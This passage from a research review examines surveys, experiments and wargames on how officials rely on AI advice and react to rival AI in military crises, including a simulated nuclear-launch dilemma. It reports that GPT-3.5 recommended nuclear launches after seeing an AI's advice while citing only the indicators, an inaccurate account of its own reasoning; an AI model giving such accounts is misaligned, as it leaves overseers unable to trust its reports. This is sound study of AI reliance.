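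More than half of respondents (54%) also expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% expected it to reduce the risk. Some 62% placed AI speeding up decisions beyond human command among their top three military concerns. These are informed forecasts of what other people will do, and the survey did not ask respondents to use AI advice themselves.

### National security professionals who discounted advice

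In their written answers, some of these respondents named overreliance and automation bias as dangers. In an earlier experiment by Logg, Minson and Moore, national security professionals relied too little on algorithmic advice. The researchers asked people for numerical forecasts and gave them advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. One question asked for the probability of North American sanctions on a country in response to cyber attacks.

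NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), a summary of a briefing by Logg, reports that ordinary people relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than ordinary people did, and this made their forecasts less accurate.

Professionals should usually give advice less weight than lay people, because their own estimates are better. The loss of accuracy is what shows that they went too far. Under the same assumptions as the earlier formula for the best weight on advice, giving the advice a weight *w* leaves an expected squared error of

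(1 − *w*)² × V<sub>p</sub> + *w*² × V<sub>a</sub>,

where V<sub>p</sub> and V<sub>a</sub> are again the error variances of the person and the advice. Suppose that a professional is typically off by 10 percentage points, a lay person by 15 and the algorithm by 8. These numbers are invented, but they show how a professional could lose an advantage by ignoring advice.

| | Typical error alone | Weight on advice | Typical error after advice |
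|---|---|---|---|
| Lay person | 15 points | 0.60 | 7.7 points |
| Professional who discounts advice | 10 points | 0.20 | 8.2 points |
| Professional who weights it correctly | 10 points | 0.61 | 6.2 points |

The professional who discounts the advice still does better than they would alone, but worse than a lay person who knows much less about the subject. In this example, the right weight on the algorithm's advice is 0.61 for the professional and 0.78 for the lay person, so the professional should rely on it somewhat less than the lay person, but with a weight much higher than 0.20.

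This behaviour counts as algorithm aversion, but the professionals may not have disliked algorithms in particular. Logg and colleagues found that people with forecasting expertise had a weaker preference for advice labelled as algorithmic, which could happen if experts pay less attention to advice from anyone. Similarly, the West Point cadets in the aircraft test switched less often than the public, whether the advice came from the AI or the human analyst. If professionals are confident in their own judgment, explaining how the algorithm works may not help much. Showing them their forecasting record beside the algorithm's might help more, although Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments suggest it could also backfire.

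The experiment is also several years old. Its "algorithm" supplied a number, and professionals may respond quite differently to a language model that gives reasons for its answer.

### Why stated trust can fail to predict use

A trust rating doesn't measure how sure people are of their own judgment, which also affects whether they should follow advice. An officer who thinks an AI system is right 60% of the time should follow it if the alternative is guessing between two explanations. A colleague who trusts the system more, and thinks it is right 85% of the time, should still overrule it if they are 90% sure of a different answer.

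People also use systems because they have to. Lushenko notes that officers may have no choice about adopting AI if policymakers and senior commanders order it. He adds that trust can be partly a performance, because subordinates adapt to the culture their leaders set. An officer who doubts a system may still follow its recommendations to avoid having to justify ignoring them to a superior. Another may praise AI in a questionnaire because the service is investing in it, but quietly disregard its output.

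Questionnaires measure considered opinions, which busy people may never stop to form. The students in Skitka's simulator study relied on their aid too much even though they underestimated it, so asking them about trust would have missed the problem. In a preprint cited in *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, Logg and Schlund (2024) propose the difference between hypothetical and real judgments as a simple explanation for why some studies find algorithm aversion and others find algorithm appreciation. Even researchers predicted the opposite of what happened when Logg and colleagues asked them how people would respond to algorithmic advice.

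Stated attitudes can help predict behaviour. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its mistakes. But Kahn and colleagues found no link between trust in AI and following its wrong advice, so the relationship seems to depend on the task and the questions asked. Lushenko could test it fairly easily by asking war college officers to rate a decision-support system and then giving the same officers its advice in a crisis exercise. If the officers who rated the system highest were also the most likely to accept wrong recommendations, surveys like his would be a cheap way to identify people at risk of automation bias.

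Officers' opinions also matter because war college graduates help decide which systems their services develop and how they train people to use them. If these officers insist on human control and high precision, the systems used in a future crisis may have more of both.

### Decisions under pressure

Neither survey put respondents under the pressure of a crisis. Lushenko acknowledges that his experiment does not reproduce stresses such as anxiety and lack of sleep. The Institute for Security and Technology's survey took 30 to 50 minutes, and respondents could complete it over several sittings. A leader with ten minutes to respond to a missile warning might rely on AI more than these answers suggest, because there would be no time to check it. But a frightened leader might reject a correct assessment, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did.

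The forecasting experiment measures reliance, and it resembles the work analysts do before a crisis, when they estimate the chance of an attack. It did not require anyone to act on a forecast, so it offers only indirect evidence about escalation. If professionals give good algorithmic forecasts too little weight, the effect depends on whether their own estimates are higher or lower than the algorithm's. An analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 60% and disregards an algorithm's well-founded estimate of 20% could push a government towards mobilising against an attack that is unlikely. If the estimates were reversed, disregarding the algorithm could leave the government unprepared.

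## Survey scenarios about escalation, false warnings and AI attacks

Several survey experiments put respondents in a crisis between states and ask whether they would use force. In some, AI advises the respondent's own government, so the answers show how much respondents rely on it, for example whether they act on its warning. In others, the adversary uses the AI, and the answers show how respondents react to a threat or an accident, such as an enemy's AI killing soldiers, rather than whether they would rely on AI themselves.

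### American experts judge AI analysis and AI accidents

*Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments with US national security experts that varied the use of AI on both sides. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when human analysts had. They also thought an accident that killed American troops was more deserving of retaliation if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators.

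AI on their own side therefore made the experts more restrained, while AI on the other side made them more aggressive. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, which matters because a fall in willingness to strike from 60% to 55% would hardly change a crisis, while a fall to 30% could.

The restraint looks like distrust of the AI's analysis. If so, its effect should depend on what the intelligence says. Suppose that an official thinks there is a 30% chance of an attack, and believes that human analysts are right 80% of the time and the AI 70% of the time, whether or not an attack is coming. When the analysts warn of an attack, the official should raise the estimate to

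(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 63%.

The same calculation gives the other three cases.

| Report | Chance of attack if humans wrote it | Chance of attack if AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| An attack is coming | 63% | 50% |
| No attack is coming | 10% | 16% |

An official who would strike first only if the chance of an attack were above 60% would act on the analysts' warning but not on the AI's. An official who would mobilise reserves if that chance were above 12% would mobilise if the AI reported no attack, but not if the analysts did. Distrust of AI analysis reduces the use of force when the intelligence is alarming, but could increase it when the intelligence is reassuring. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's result therefore does not show that AI analysis calms crises in general.

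Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg interpret the response to accidents as a sign that practitioners are less forgiving of AI systems than of humans who make comparable mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar pattern in forecasting, where people lost confidence in a model after seeing it err. But losing confidence in a model is different from wanting to punish the state that owns it. The experts may have blamed the rival government for fielding a weapon it could not control. They may also have feared more accidents, since every copy of a weapon could share the same faulty software, while a careless operator is only one person. An experiment could separate these motives by telling some respondents that the rival had already withdrawn the weapon. If they still wanted more retaliation for an AI accident than for a human one, fear of more accidents could not be the reason.

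This result suggests that when a government's AI weapon has killed foreign troops, trying to calm the crisis by pointing out that nobody ordered the attack could make matters worse. In *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, a talk summary from the Cato Institute, Lin-Greenberg argues more broadly that theories of how states behave often depend on what leaders believe about a rival, and that AI can change those beliefs.

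The experts answered before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so few of them had probably used a capable language model. They may now trust AI analysis more, or know more about how it fails.

### A false warning of a North Korean attack

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that an officer in the same position could trust an AI system too much to suspect an error.

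Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* describes an experiment that recreates Petrov's dilemma. Tao ran it for an undergraduate thesis and summarised the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. The 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each, they had 1 minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, and decide whether to strike first.

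The control group saw only the indicators. The other two groups also saw a risk assessment based on the same indicators. They believed that it came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao had manipulated it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI was reliable in all four for one of these two groups but failed once for the other, giving a clearly unreasonable high-risk assessment of a low-risk situation.

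In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Tao measured automation bias as the difference between the share of people who launched with AI advice and the share who launched without it.

| Group | Share who launched in the fifth crisis | Number of people (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
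| AI with no earlier failure | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI with one earlier failure | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

Tao's summary gives the percentages. The numbers of people are the only ones that fit those percentages and the total of 113, and they reproduce Tao's reported p-value of 0.967 for the difference between the first and third groups.

The reliable AI raised launches by about 23 percentage points, but the groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 41 points. If nine of the 35 people with the reliable AI had launched instead of 11, the difference from the control group would no longer be significant at the 5% level. Most of the 35 people (24) rejected the AI's recommendation to start a nuclear war.

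The people who launched must have given the AI a lot of weight. Across all the crises, participants tended to launch once they thought an attack was more than about 61% likely. Someone who read the indicators in the fifth crisis as a 20% risk, and then saw the AI's 67%, would reach 61% only by giving the advice a weight of

(61 − 20) / (67 − 20) = 0.87.

Some may not have revised their estimate at all and simply followed the recommendation to strike.

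### Whether participants were wrong to trust the warning

Participants had some good reasons to rely on the AI. The time limit allowed about four seconds per indicator, so a summary was useful, and the system had a perfect record of four successes out of four. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate reliability from a short record, adds one success and one failure to those observed, which gives the system a 5/6, or 83%, chance of being right the next time.

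However, Tao's participants could read every indicator behind the AI's assessment, whereas Petrov could not inspect what the satellites had detected. When 25 mostly unremarkable indicators produce a 67% risk of nuclear attack, an error in the assessment is a likely explanation. An irreversible decision also calls for more checking than a forecast does. Automation bias reasonably describes the launches, although a fairer test would give participants more time.

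The AI's single failure apparently removed the bias, and Tao recommends simulating such failures when training nuclear operators. After three successes in four crises, the rule of succession gives the AI a 4/6, or 67%, chance of being right in the next one, but participants launched no more often than people with no AI. They may have lost confidence in the whole system, as people did in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. Or they may have come to distrust only its high-risk assessments, since the earlier failure was also a high-risk assessment of a low-risk situation. In that case, they were right to disregard the AI in the fifth crisis and might still have followed it in others.

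Tao's design cannot distinguish these explanations because the AI was wrong in the only test crisis, so anyone who ignored it made the right decision, whatever their reason. A watch officer who dismisses every warning after one simulated failure would correctly dismiss a false alarm like Petrov's but could miss a real attack. A second test crisis, in which the AI correctly detects an attack that the indicators barely reveal, would show whether the training improves judgment or only makes people more sceptical.

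Tao's participants saw some attacks and some false alarms, while operators of a real early-warning system would see it correctly report "no attack" day after day. Operators could learn little from that record about whether an alarm is true. Suppose that a system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and that real attacks occur on one day in 100,000. There would be ten false alarms for every true one, so an alarm would be true only 9% of the time, although the system is right on 99.99% of days. The chance of an attack is higher during a crisis, which makes an alarm more credible, but nobody knows by how much. Horowitz adds that developers would have to train such an algorithm on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones.

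Horowitz argues that people tend to overrate a new technology, which leads to automation bias, and may later underrate it after it has improved. A long run of correct reports could sustain the early overconfidence, and a single well-publicised failure could cause the later distrust. Results from Tao's two AI groups suggest that both changes can happen within a few minutes.

### How much weight Tao's experiment can bear

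The experiment is unusual in measuring both nuclear escalation and reliance on AI. However, it comes from an undergraduate thesis that no journal has reviewed, and it used only one test scenario. About 68% of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. Three of the 34 participants without AI advice started a nuclear war on weak evidence, which suggests that some participants did not treat the decision as a real official would.

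Tao acknowledges that the experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show that the warning was more persuasive because it came from AI. Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation also lacked this comparison.

Tao gives reasons to expect either less or more automation bias in a real crisis. Officials might check the evidence more carefully when millions of lives were at stake, and they may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would be under greater stress, might have years of good experience with the system, and could face thousands of indicators instead of 25.

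The direction of the main result is plausible, since Lyell and Coiera's review also found more errors with consistently accurate aids. The threefold increase in launches is too uncertain to use as an estimate for real officers, let alone presidents.

Tao also gave the survey to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI language models, running it ten times per condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 cited only the indicators to explain its decision, not the AI's advice.

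Ten runs of one model are more like ten answers from one person than answers from ten people, and newer models may behave differently. The result is still a reason for caution about using one AI system to check another. If the second system sees the first one's conclusion, its agreement may not be independent confirmation. Tao therefore recommends training such systems differently from each other and keeping each from seeing the other's output.

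### Britons respond to an automated nuclear threat

An adversary may also put AI in charge of its own weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether this would make nuclear threats more effective. A leader who threatens a nuclear-armed state has trouble being believed, because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car wins, because the other driver now has to swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer might similarly make a threat more believable, because the leader could no longer back down.

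Researchers surveyed 800 British adults in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of the UK Parliament in October 2024. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. Everyone first read a vague version of the warning that did not mention nuclear use. Members of the public then read one of two explicit nuclear threats, chosen at random: one in which humans kept control of the weapons, or one in which an AI system would launch them automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. The members of Parliament read both threats, in random order.

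Explicit threats strongly affected public opinion whether or not they involved AI. In the first survey, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed its red line rose from 35% after the vague threat to 56% after an explicit one. Support for using missiles and strike aircraft fell from 54% to 45%.

In the first survey, respondents put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when humans kept control. They also put the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. When the threat was automated, 20% strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9% when humans kept control.

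Respondents in the first survey read that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and the matching one about Putin's control from the second survey. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the additional effect on their willingness to cross the red line was no longer statistically significant.

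The members of Parliament responded differently. They thought nuclear use was about equally likely whether humans kept control (38.5%) or the threat was automated (39.1%), and they did not consider an accident significantly more likely with automation. But they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, equivalent to ten or eleven of the 117 members.

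Oddly, automation changed what members would support without changing how likely they thought nuclear use was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have been less certain of their estimates for the automated system. This explanation works only if members dislike unknown odds, as many people do. A member who compares only the average harm from each option should make the same decision whether they are confident or unsure of a 39% estimate.

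Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite loss should decide what a person does. The comparison does not help much, because if members treated nuclear war as an infinite loss, a 38.5% chance would already make them back down, and automation could make no further difference.

They also suggest that an unprecedented automated threat would make it easier to justify backing down to voters, which would explain why support changed while the estimate did not. A simple way to test this would be to ask members how they thought voters would react. The result could also be due to chance, since automation had a significant effect on only one of the three outcomes.

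In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe effects of 9 to 13 percentage points as "meaningful but modest". They also write that members were more willing to back down from protecting Estonia. This somewhat overstates the result, because a member could oppose missiles and air strikes but still favour sending troops or supplies.

The scenario also told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real government would have to judge whether a state was bluffing about having automated its arsenal, and Schwartz and Horowitz consider such a claim extremely hard to verify. The effects would probably have been smaller if respondents had doubted that the system was automated.

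These surveys measure willingness to escalate but not reliance on AI, because respondents received no advice. In the short run, the automated threat made respondents more cautious. Over the longer run, though, leaders who expect their adversaries to give way might automate their weapons, and a malfunction could then start a war that neither side wants.

People may respond to a rival's AI with caution before an attack and with anger after one, which could explain why the British members' reaction seems at odds with the American experts' desire to retaliate after an AI accident. The British members could still avoid an automated attack by holding back, while the American experts were judging deaths that restraint could no longer prevent.

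### Professionals hesitate when AI drives an attack

Christopher Whyte, who studies homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University, ran simulations in which emergency managers and national security professionals faced a crisis where AI had a larger or smaller role. In *Learning to trust Skynet* (2023), he also presents two experiments on how elite decision-makers perceive AI in cyber conflict.

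The VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, describes a simulation of attacks by human hackers, by hackers with some help from AI, and by AI alone. Participants hesitated more and doubted their own abilities more when AI attacked alone than in the other two cases.

Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, reports a simulation with national security decision-makers from across the United States. When participants saw AI shaping the main events, they were wary of going too far and unwilling to act assertively. They did not react this way when AI was absent or gave only limited help to human analysts. Their level of training also affected their responses.

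A third paper, "Bolts from the blue", covers two large simulations with military and policy professionals. According to the VCU Wilder School, Whyte compared a crisis without AI, one in which AI supported decisions, and one in which AI had the authority to make them. Participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge, but behaved much as people do in an ordinary crisis when it was a tactical aid. The school describes the AI as part of the officials' "toolbox", which suggests it was on their own side, so the hesitation may not be limited to AI attacks.

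Whyte attributes the hesitation to officials being unsure, at the same time, about what the system can do, who commands it and who is morally responsible for the results. He concludes that experience with a technology will not remove the hesitation by itself. An officer might understand an AI system well and still not know who would answer for its decisions.

### When hesitation is a mistake

Asking for more intelligence can be prudent or harmful, depending on how much it would improve the decision and how much damage the delay would allow. Suppose officials are 70% sure which state is behind a cyber attack, and could be 90% sure after another day of investigation. If retaliating against the wrong state would do 100 units of harm, waiting reduces the expected harm from a mistake from 30 units to 10. They should wait if the attacker can do less than 20 units of further damage in that day.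 Officials might be able to wait if the attack is on a ministry's email, but probably not if it is shutting down hospitals.

Whyte seems to regard much of the restraint as desirable, because he worries about the people who did not show it. Professionals who believed that AI could fully replace their own work did not become more cautious when AI shaped the crisis, and education did less to make their decisions prudent. He calls this the "Great Machine" problem, in which people accept one broad idea about AI and overlook the differences between particular systems.

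The comparison is suggestive, but Whyte could not randomly assign people's beliefs about AI. Professionals who think a machine could do their job may have less experience, more confidence or a stronger preference for bold action. Any of these could explain why they hesitated less. A researcher could test the idea by telling a random half of the participants, before the simulation, what current AI systems cannot do.

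The self-doubt that Whyte observed might make officials more dependent on an AI adviser during an AI attack, if they had one. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation, the people who were least sure of their own judgment were the most likely to adopt the robot's answer. Participants who appear to freeze when they can only ask for more information might therefore act quickly on whatever an AI adviser recommended. This is worth testing because governments are likely to use AI advice during an AI-driven cyber attack.

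### Following AI, reacting to a rival's AI and freezing

Some of these results have more than one explanation. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts may have used less force because they distrusted the AI's analysis and relied on it less, or because AI involvement itself made them more cautious, as it did Whyte's participants. The two explanations predict different responses when the content of the intelligence changes. The table compares AI advice with the same message from a human analyst.

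| How people respond to their own AI | Use of force after a warning of attack | Use of force after a report of no attack |
|---|---|---|
| They follow it more than a human | higher | lower |
| They follow it less than a human | lower | higher |
| They freeze because AI is involved | lower | lower or unchanged |

A test that includes only warnings cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from freezing, because both reduce the use of force. Adding a reassuring report would distinguish them, as would recording how often people ask for more information. If people are freezing, better evidence of the AI's accuracy might do little to change their behaviour, while clear rules about command and responsibility might do more.

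Whyte's results give some reason to favour distrust as the explanation for the American experts. His participants did not hesitate when AI only aided human analysis, and analysing intelligence is closer to that role than to being in charge. The comparison is weak, however, because the samples and crises differed.

Measuring reactions to a rival's AI requires a separate comparison, because those reactions depend on what the adversary has done, not on what the respondent's adviser recommends. One experiment could measure all three effects by randomly varying whether the adviser is human or AI, whether the report warns of an attack, and whether humans or AI control the adversary's weapons. That makes eight versions of the same crisis. With 800 respondents, only 100 would see each version, but each main comparison would still be between two groups of 400. Recruiting 800 officials would be difficult,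 so researchers might have to show each official several versions, as Schwartz and Horowitz did with members of Parliament.

Such an experiment would also show what happens when these effects occur together. A government that receives an AI warning that a country with automated nuclear weapons is attacking might trust the warning and strike first, hold back because it expects the automated weapons to retaliate, or delay because nobody is sure how either system will behave. The existing studies measured these reactions separately, in different crises and on different scales, so they cannot show which would be strongest.

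## Wargames in which people play with or against AI

Unlike survey respondents, wargame players usually have to agree with teammates and respond to an opponent, so games also provide evidence of how people reach a decision. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) mentions, for example, which intelligence players discount and whether working in a team makes them more or less aggressive. Both matter for AI advice. A survey of individuals would not show whether a sceptical officer would talk a team out of following a bad recommendation or give way to five colleagues who find it convincing.

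The main drawback of these wargames is their small sample size. With 48 teams split evenly between two versions of a crisis, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 40 percentage points, such as 30% of teams striking in one version and 70% in the other. In the nine-country aircraft study, extensive testing of the adviser changed behaviour by less than two points. Detecting an effect that small would take roughly 10,000 teams for each version.

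Experimental conditions are also harder to control in wargames. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point out that players bring biases from their backgrounds, that their physical and mental state varies from day to day, and that the referees who judge each move add further variation. Games also give players a strong bias towards action. This bias would probably raise the use of force in every version of a game, so a difference in the use of force between versions is better evidence than the overall rate.

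Designers can regain some control by scripting the opponent's moves, so that every team faces the same crisis. Two experiments with expert players do this, one on a rival's AI and one on an AI-enabled weapon. The players' choices then don't affect what happens next, so the crisis gets worse even if a team finds a peaceful way out. This makes the wargame more like a series of survey questions.

### Not knowing how a rival uses AI

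In *Algorithmic Stability*, Jensen, Atalan and Macias tested whether knowledge of a rival's AI changes how people manage a crisis. For this study, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran two tabletop exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, who all had at least ten years of national security experience.

The players acted as Green State, which has a treaty with a small ally, Orange State. Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival, disputes a maritime border with Orange. The researchers invented the countries so that players would be less influenced by their opinions of China or Russia.

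CSIS randomly assigned players to two groups in separate rooms and gave both the same briefing, except for one intelligence estimate. One group learned how extensively Purple used AI across its armed forces and government. The other knew that Purple had such AI, but not how Purple used it. The crisis then worsened over three rounds, whatever the players did.

| Round | Purple's moves | Players' choices |
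|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confronts Orange | Three of 24 diplomatic, informational, military or economic responses |
| 2 | Fires cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four Green advisers and perhaps 20 Orange personnel | A military response, and which part of Purple's battle network to attack |
| 3 | Attacks Orange's leaders and Green's satellites, early-warning radars and airfields, and threatens nuclear use | A further military response and target |

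A battle network is the chain of sensors, communications, data processing, decision systems and weapons that a modern force uses to fight. In the second and third rounds, players also rated the risk that their response would lead to nuclear escalation.

| Comparison | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of response in round 1 | mixed | mixed | no |
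| Intensity of response in round 1 | more at the lowest level (10 choices against 4) | more at the middle level (23 choices against 14) | no |
| Preferred target | decision systems | weapons | no |
| Rated risk of nuclear escalation | similar | similar | no |
| Military response in round 3 | limited strikes | stronger conventional strikes | yes |

CSIS concludes that varying levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy, and that AI "does not pose risks on its own". The experiment cannot support either claim, because the level of AI did not vary. Both groups faced a rival that used AI, and differed only in what they knew about its AI. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the study needs a version in which the rival has no AI.

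The groups were also small, with about 15 players in each, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 50 percentage points or more. Players discussed the crisis within their groups. If they did so before choosing, one persuasive player could have swayed their whole group, and the two exercises would provide closer to four independent observations than 29.

The one significant difference, in round 3, needs the same caution because CSIS describes at least six comparisons. If AI knowledge had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one of six would be significant at the 5% level would still be about one in four.

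The result is plausible, though, because players who did not know how Purple used AI spoke of "escalating to de-escalate", hoping that a strong conventional blow would make up for their lack of knowledge. They had also chosen more middle-intensity responses in round 1, apparently to probe what Purple could do. Whyte's professionals, by contrast, hesitated when they were unsure about an AI system. But AI was shaping or running events in his simulations, whereas the CSIS players generally assumed that human leaders were in charge of Purple. The CSIS players also had a treaty ally under attack, which made waiting harder to justify.

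In the discussions, players in the first group said that they were signalling to Purple's algorithms as well as to its leaders, which their choices alone would not have revealed. They worried that an automated warning system might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack, but still wanted the flights because they needed the information. Others feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from old data and giving worse advice. Experienced officials can evidently foresee how their actions might mislead a rival's AI, and may take the risk anyway.

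No AI advised the players, so the study is relevant to escalation but not to reliance on AI advice. It offers weak evidence that ignorance about a rival's AI makes people use more force once fighting has begun.

### Teams decide whether to let an AI system fire

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring reliance, because its players had to decide how much control to give an AI-enabled weapon. The 214 players had backgrounds in academia, intelligence, military service or government, and formed 48 teams. Each team acted as senior American officials advising the president during a crisis near Taiwan in 2026.

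In one wargame, Chinese militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously close to a US carrier group and have fired light weapons at a helicopter. The group's commander wants to switch on a new system that links the ships' defences, tells friend from foe and prioritises targets. It can fire by itself or leave the final decision to a person. According to the briefing, full autonomy makes it 25–30% more effective in combat. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

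Teams recommended one or more rules of engagement from a list of seven. The options ranged from letting the AI choose targets and fire to having the ships hold fire at all costs. In between, the AI would choose targets and a person would fire, or a person would do both.

The researchers randomly varied the system's tested accuracy at assessing threats (70–85% or 95–99%) and its crew's training (basic or extensive). Neither had a detectable effect on what the human teams recommended.

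This result is weak evidence that the teams failed to calibrate their reliance on the AI. A system that is wrong in up to 30% of cases deserves less freedom to fire than one that is wrong in 1%, but with about 24 teams at each level of accuracy, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of even 20 or 30 percentage points. The accuracy figure was also a single line in a long briefing, and some teams may have paid little attention to it. In Lushenko's conjoint experiment, by contrast, war college officers rated more precise systems as more trustworthy.

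Some teams may also have had a good reason to treat the two systems alike. The second part of the scenario mentions hundreds of incidents over three days. If the system assessed 300 encounters and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> = 95%

even at 99% accuracy. A team that thought a single wrongful shooting could start a war would want a person to make the firing decision in both cases. A team that cared most about American lives should have seen a large difference, since a 99% accurate system would make about three mistakes and an 85% accurate one about 45. The president had put American lives first, so accuracy should have mattered to at least some teams. Recording their reasons for choosing each rule would show whether they had considered it.

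In the second move, every team learned that the president had switched the system on, whatever the team had advised, and that a destroyer had opened fire on the militia boats and caused many casualties. The researchers told the teams that the system had not performed as intended, then varied how China reacted. In one version, China claimed control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan, and American intelligence reported that Xi Jinping had said the time was ripe for reunification. In the other, China protested and announced exercises, but its boats withdrew.

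China's reaction did affect the teams' choices. This does not establish that experts care more about an adversary's intentions than about the quality of their own AI, because the two Chinese reactions were dramatically different, while the two descriptions of the weapon differed by a few words. The design also cannot isolate how AI involvement changes people's response to an accident, because no team faced the same shooting by a human crew. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg made that comparison, but only for a rival's weapon.

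Teams were fairly consistent across the two moves. Those that chose aggressive options in the first move had a 94% probability of doing so again in the second, compared with 65% for those that first chose de-escalatory options. These rates are less alarming than they look because the researchers counted 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare groups. The consistency is also a problem for small games, because if chance puts a few more hawkish teams in one group than in the other, their preferences can hide the effect of a treatment or be mistaken for one.

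### Whether language models can replace the players

If language models behaved like experts, researchers could run thousands of games and avoid the shortage of players. Lamparth and colleagues tested whether they do by having three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same crisis. The models showed no statistically significant difference from people in how often they chose about half of the 21 possible actions. By this measure, GPT-3.5, the oldest model, matched the human teams on 16 actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine.

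All three models were more likely than people to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, so not every difference was towards escalation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing than people to let the AI system choose targets while a person fired.

The simulated discussions were much less like the real ones. Simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to disagree. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the result. Real teams behave differently depending on their members, and a study of trust in AI needs that variation to show which people rely too much on its advice. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may play characters better, but researchers would have to compare their behaviour with that of human players before using them in place of people.

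### Switching on autonomy to send a message

In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues describe a game in which players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems. To signal resolve, the players changed how much autonomy these systems had. The systems' speed then led to unintended escalation.

RAND calls the report exploratory, and one game cannot show how often this would happen. But the game does suggest that how much control people give a machine is a poor measure of their trust in it. A commander might doubt an autonomous system and still switch it on because the risk of an accident frightens the other side. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the same tactic in their comparison with a driver who throws away the steering wheel. Better calibrated trust would not prevent this kind of escalation, because the commander already knows the system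 could make a mistake.

### Recent games and the missing adviser

A wargame could measure reliance and escalation together by giving some teams an AI adviser and others a human one. Several games from 2025 and 2026 involve AI in other ways. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a Chinese general in a game that Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran in autumn 2025. His team thought it was being cautious, but its AI-enabled system malfunctioned and killed American troops. As in Lamparth and colleagues' game, the players had to deal with the consequences of an AI weapon's failure.

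RAND has run a series of exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players who thought AGI would give a decisive lead to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive American response, even if this meant bypassing normal government procedures. The result shows that when countries compete to develop AI, beliefs about it can affect escalation even if nobody is using it for advice.

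*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) compared people with a language model more directly. One committee of human players and one run by GPT-4 managed the same crisis, in which Chinese ships blocked help for a disabled American destroyer near Taiwan. According to the National Security Institute at George Mason University, which published the report, the people consistently raised the stakes and showed they were willing to confront China directly, while GPT-4 played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

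The game had only one committee of each kind, so the difference could be due to who was in the human group. Still, the result is a useful counterexample to the assumption that AI is always more aggressive than people. The two committees played separately, so the game did not test whether the people would have followed GPT-4's defensive suggestions.

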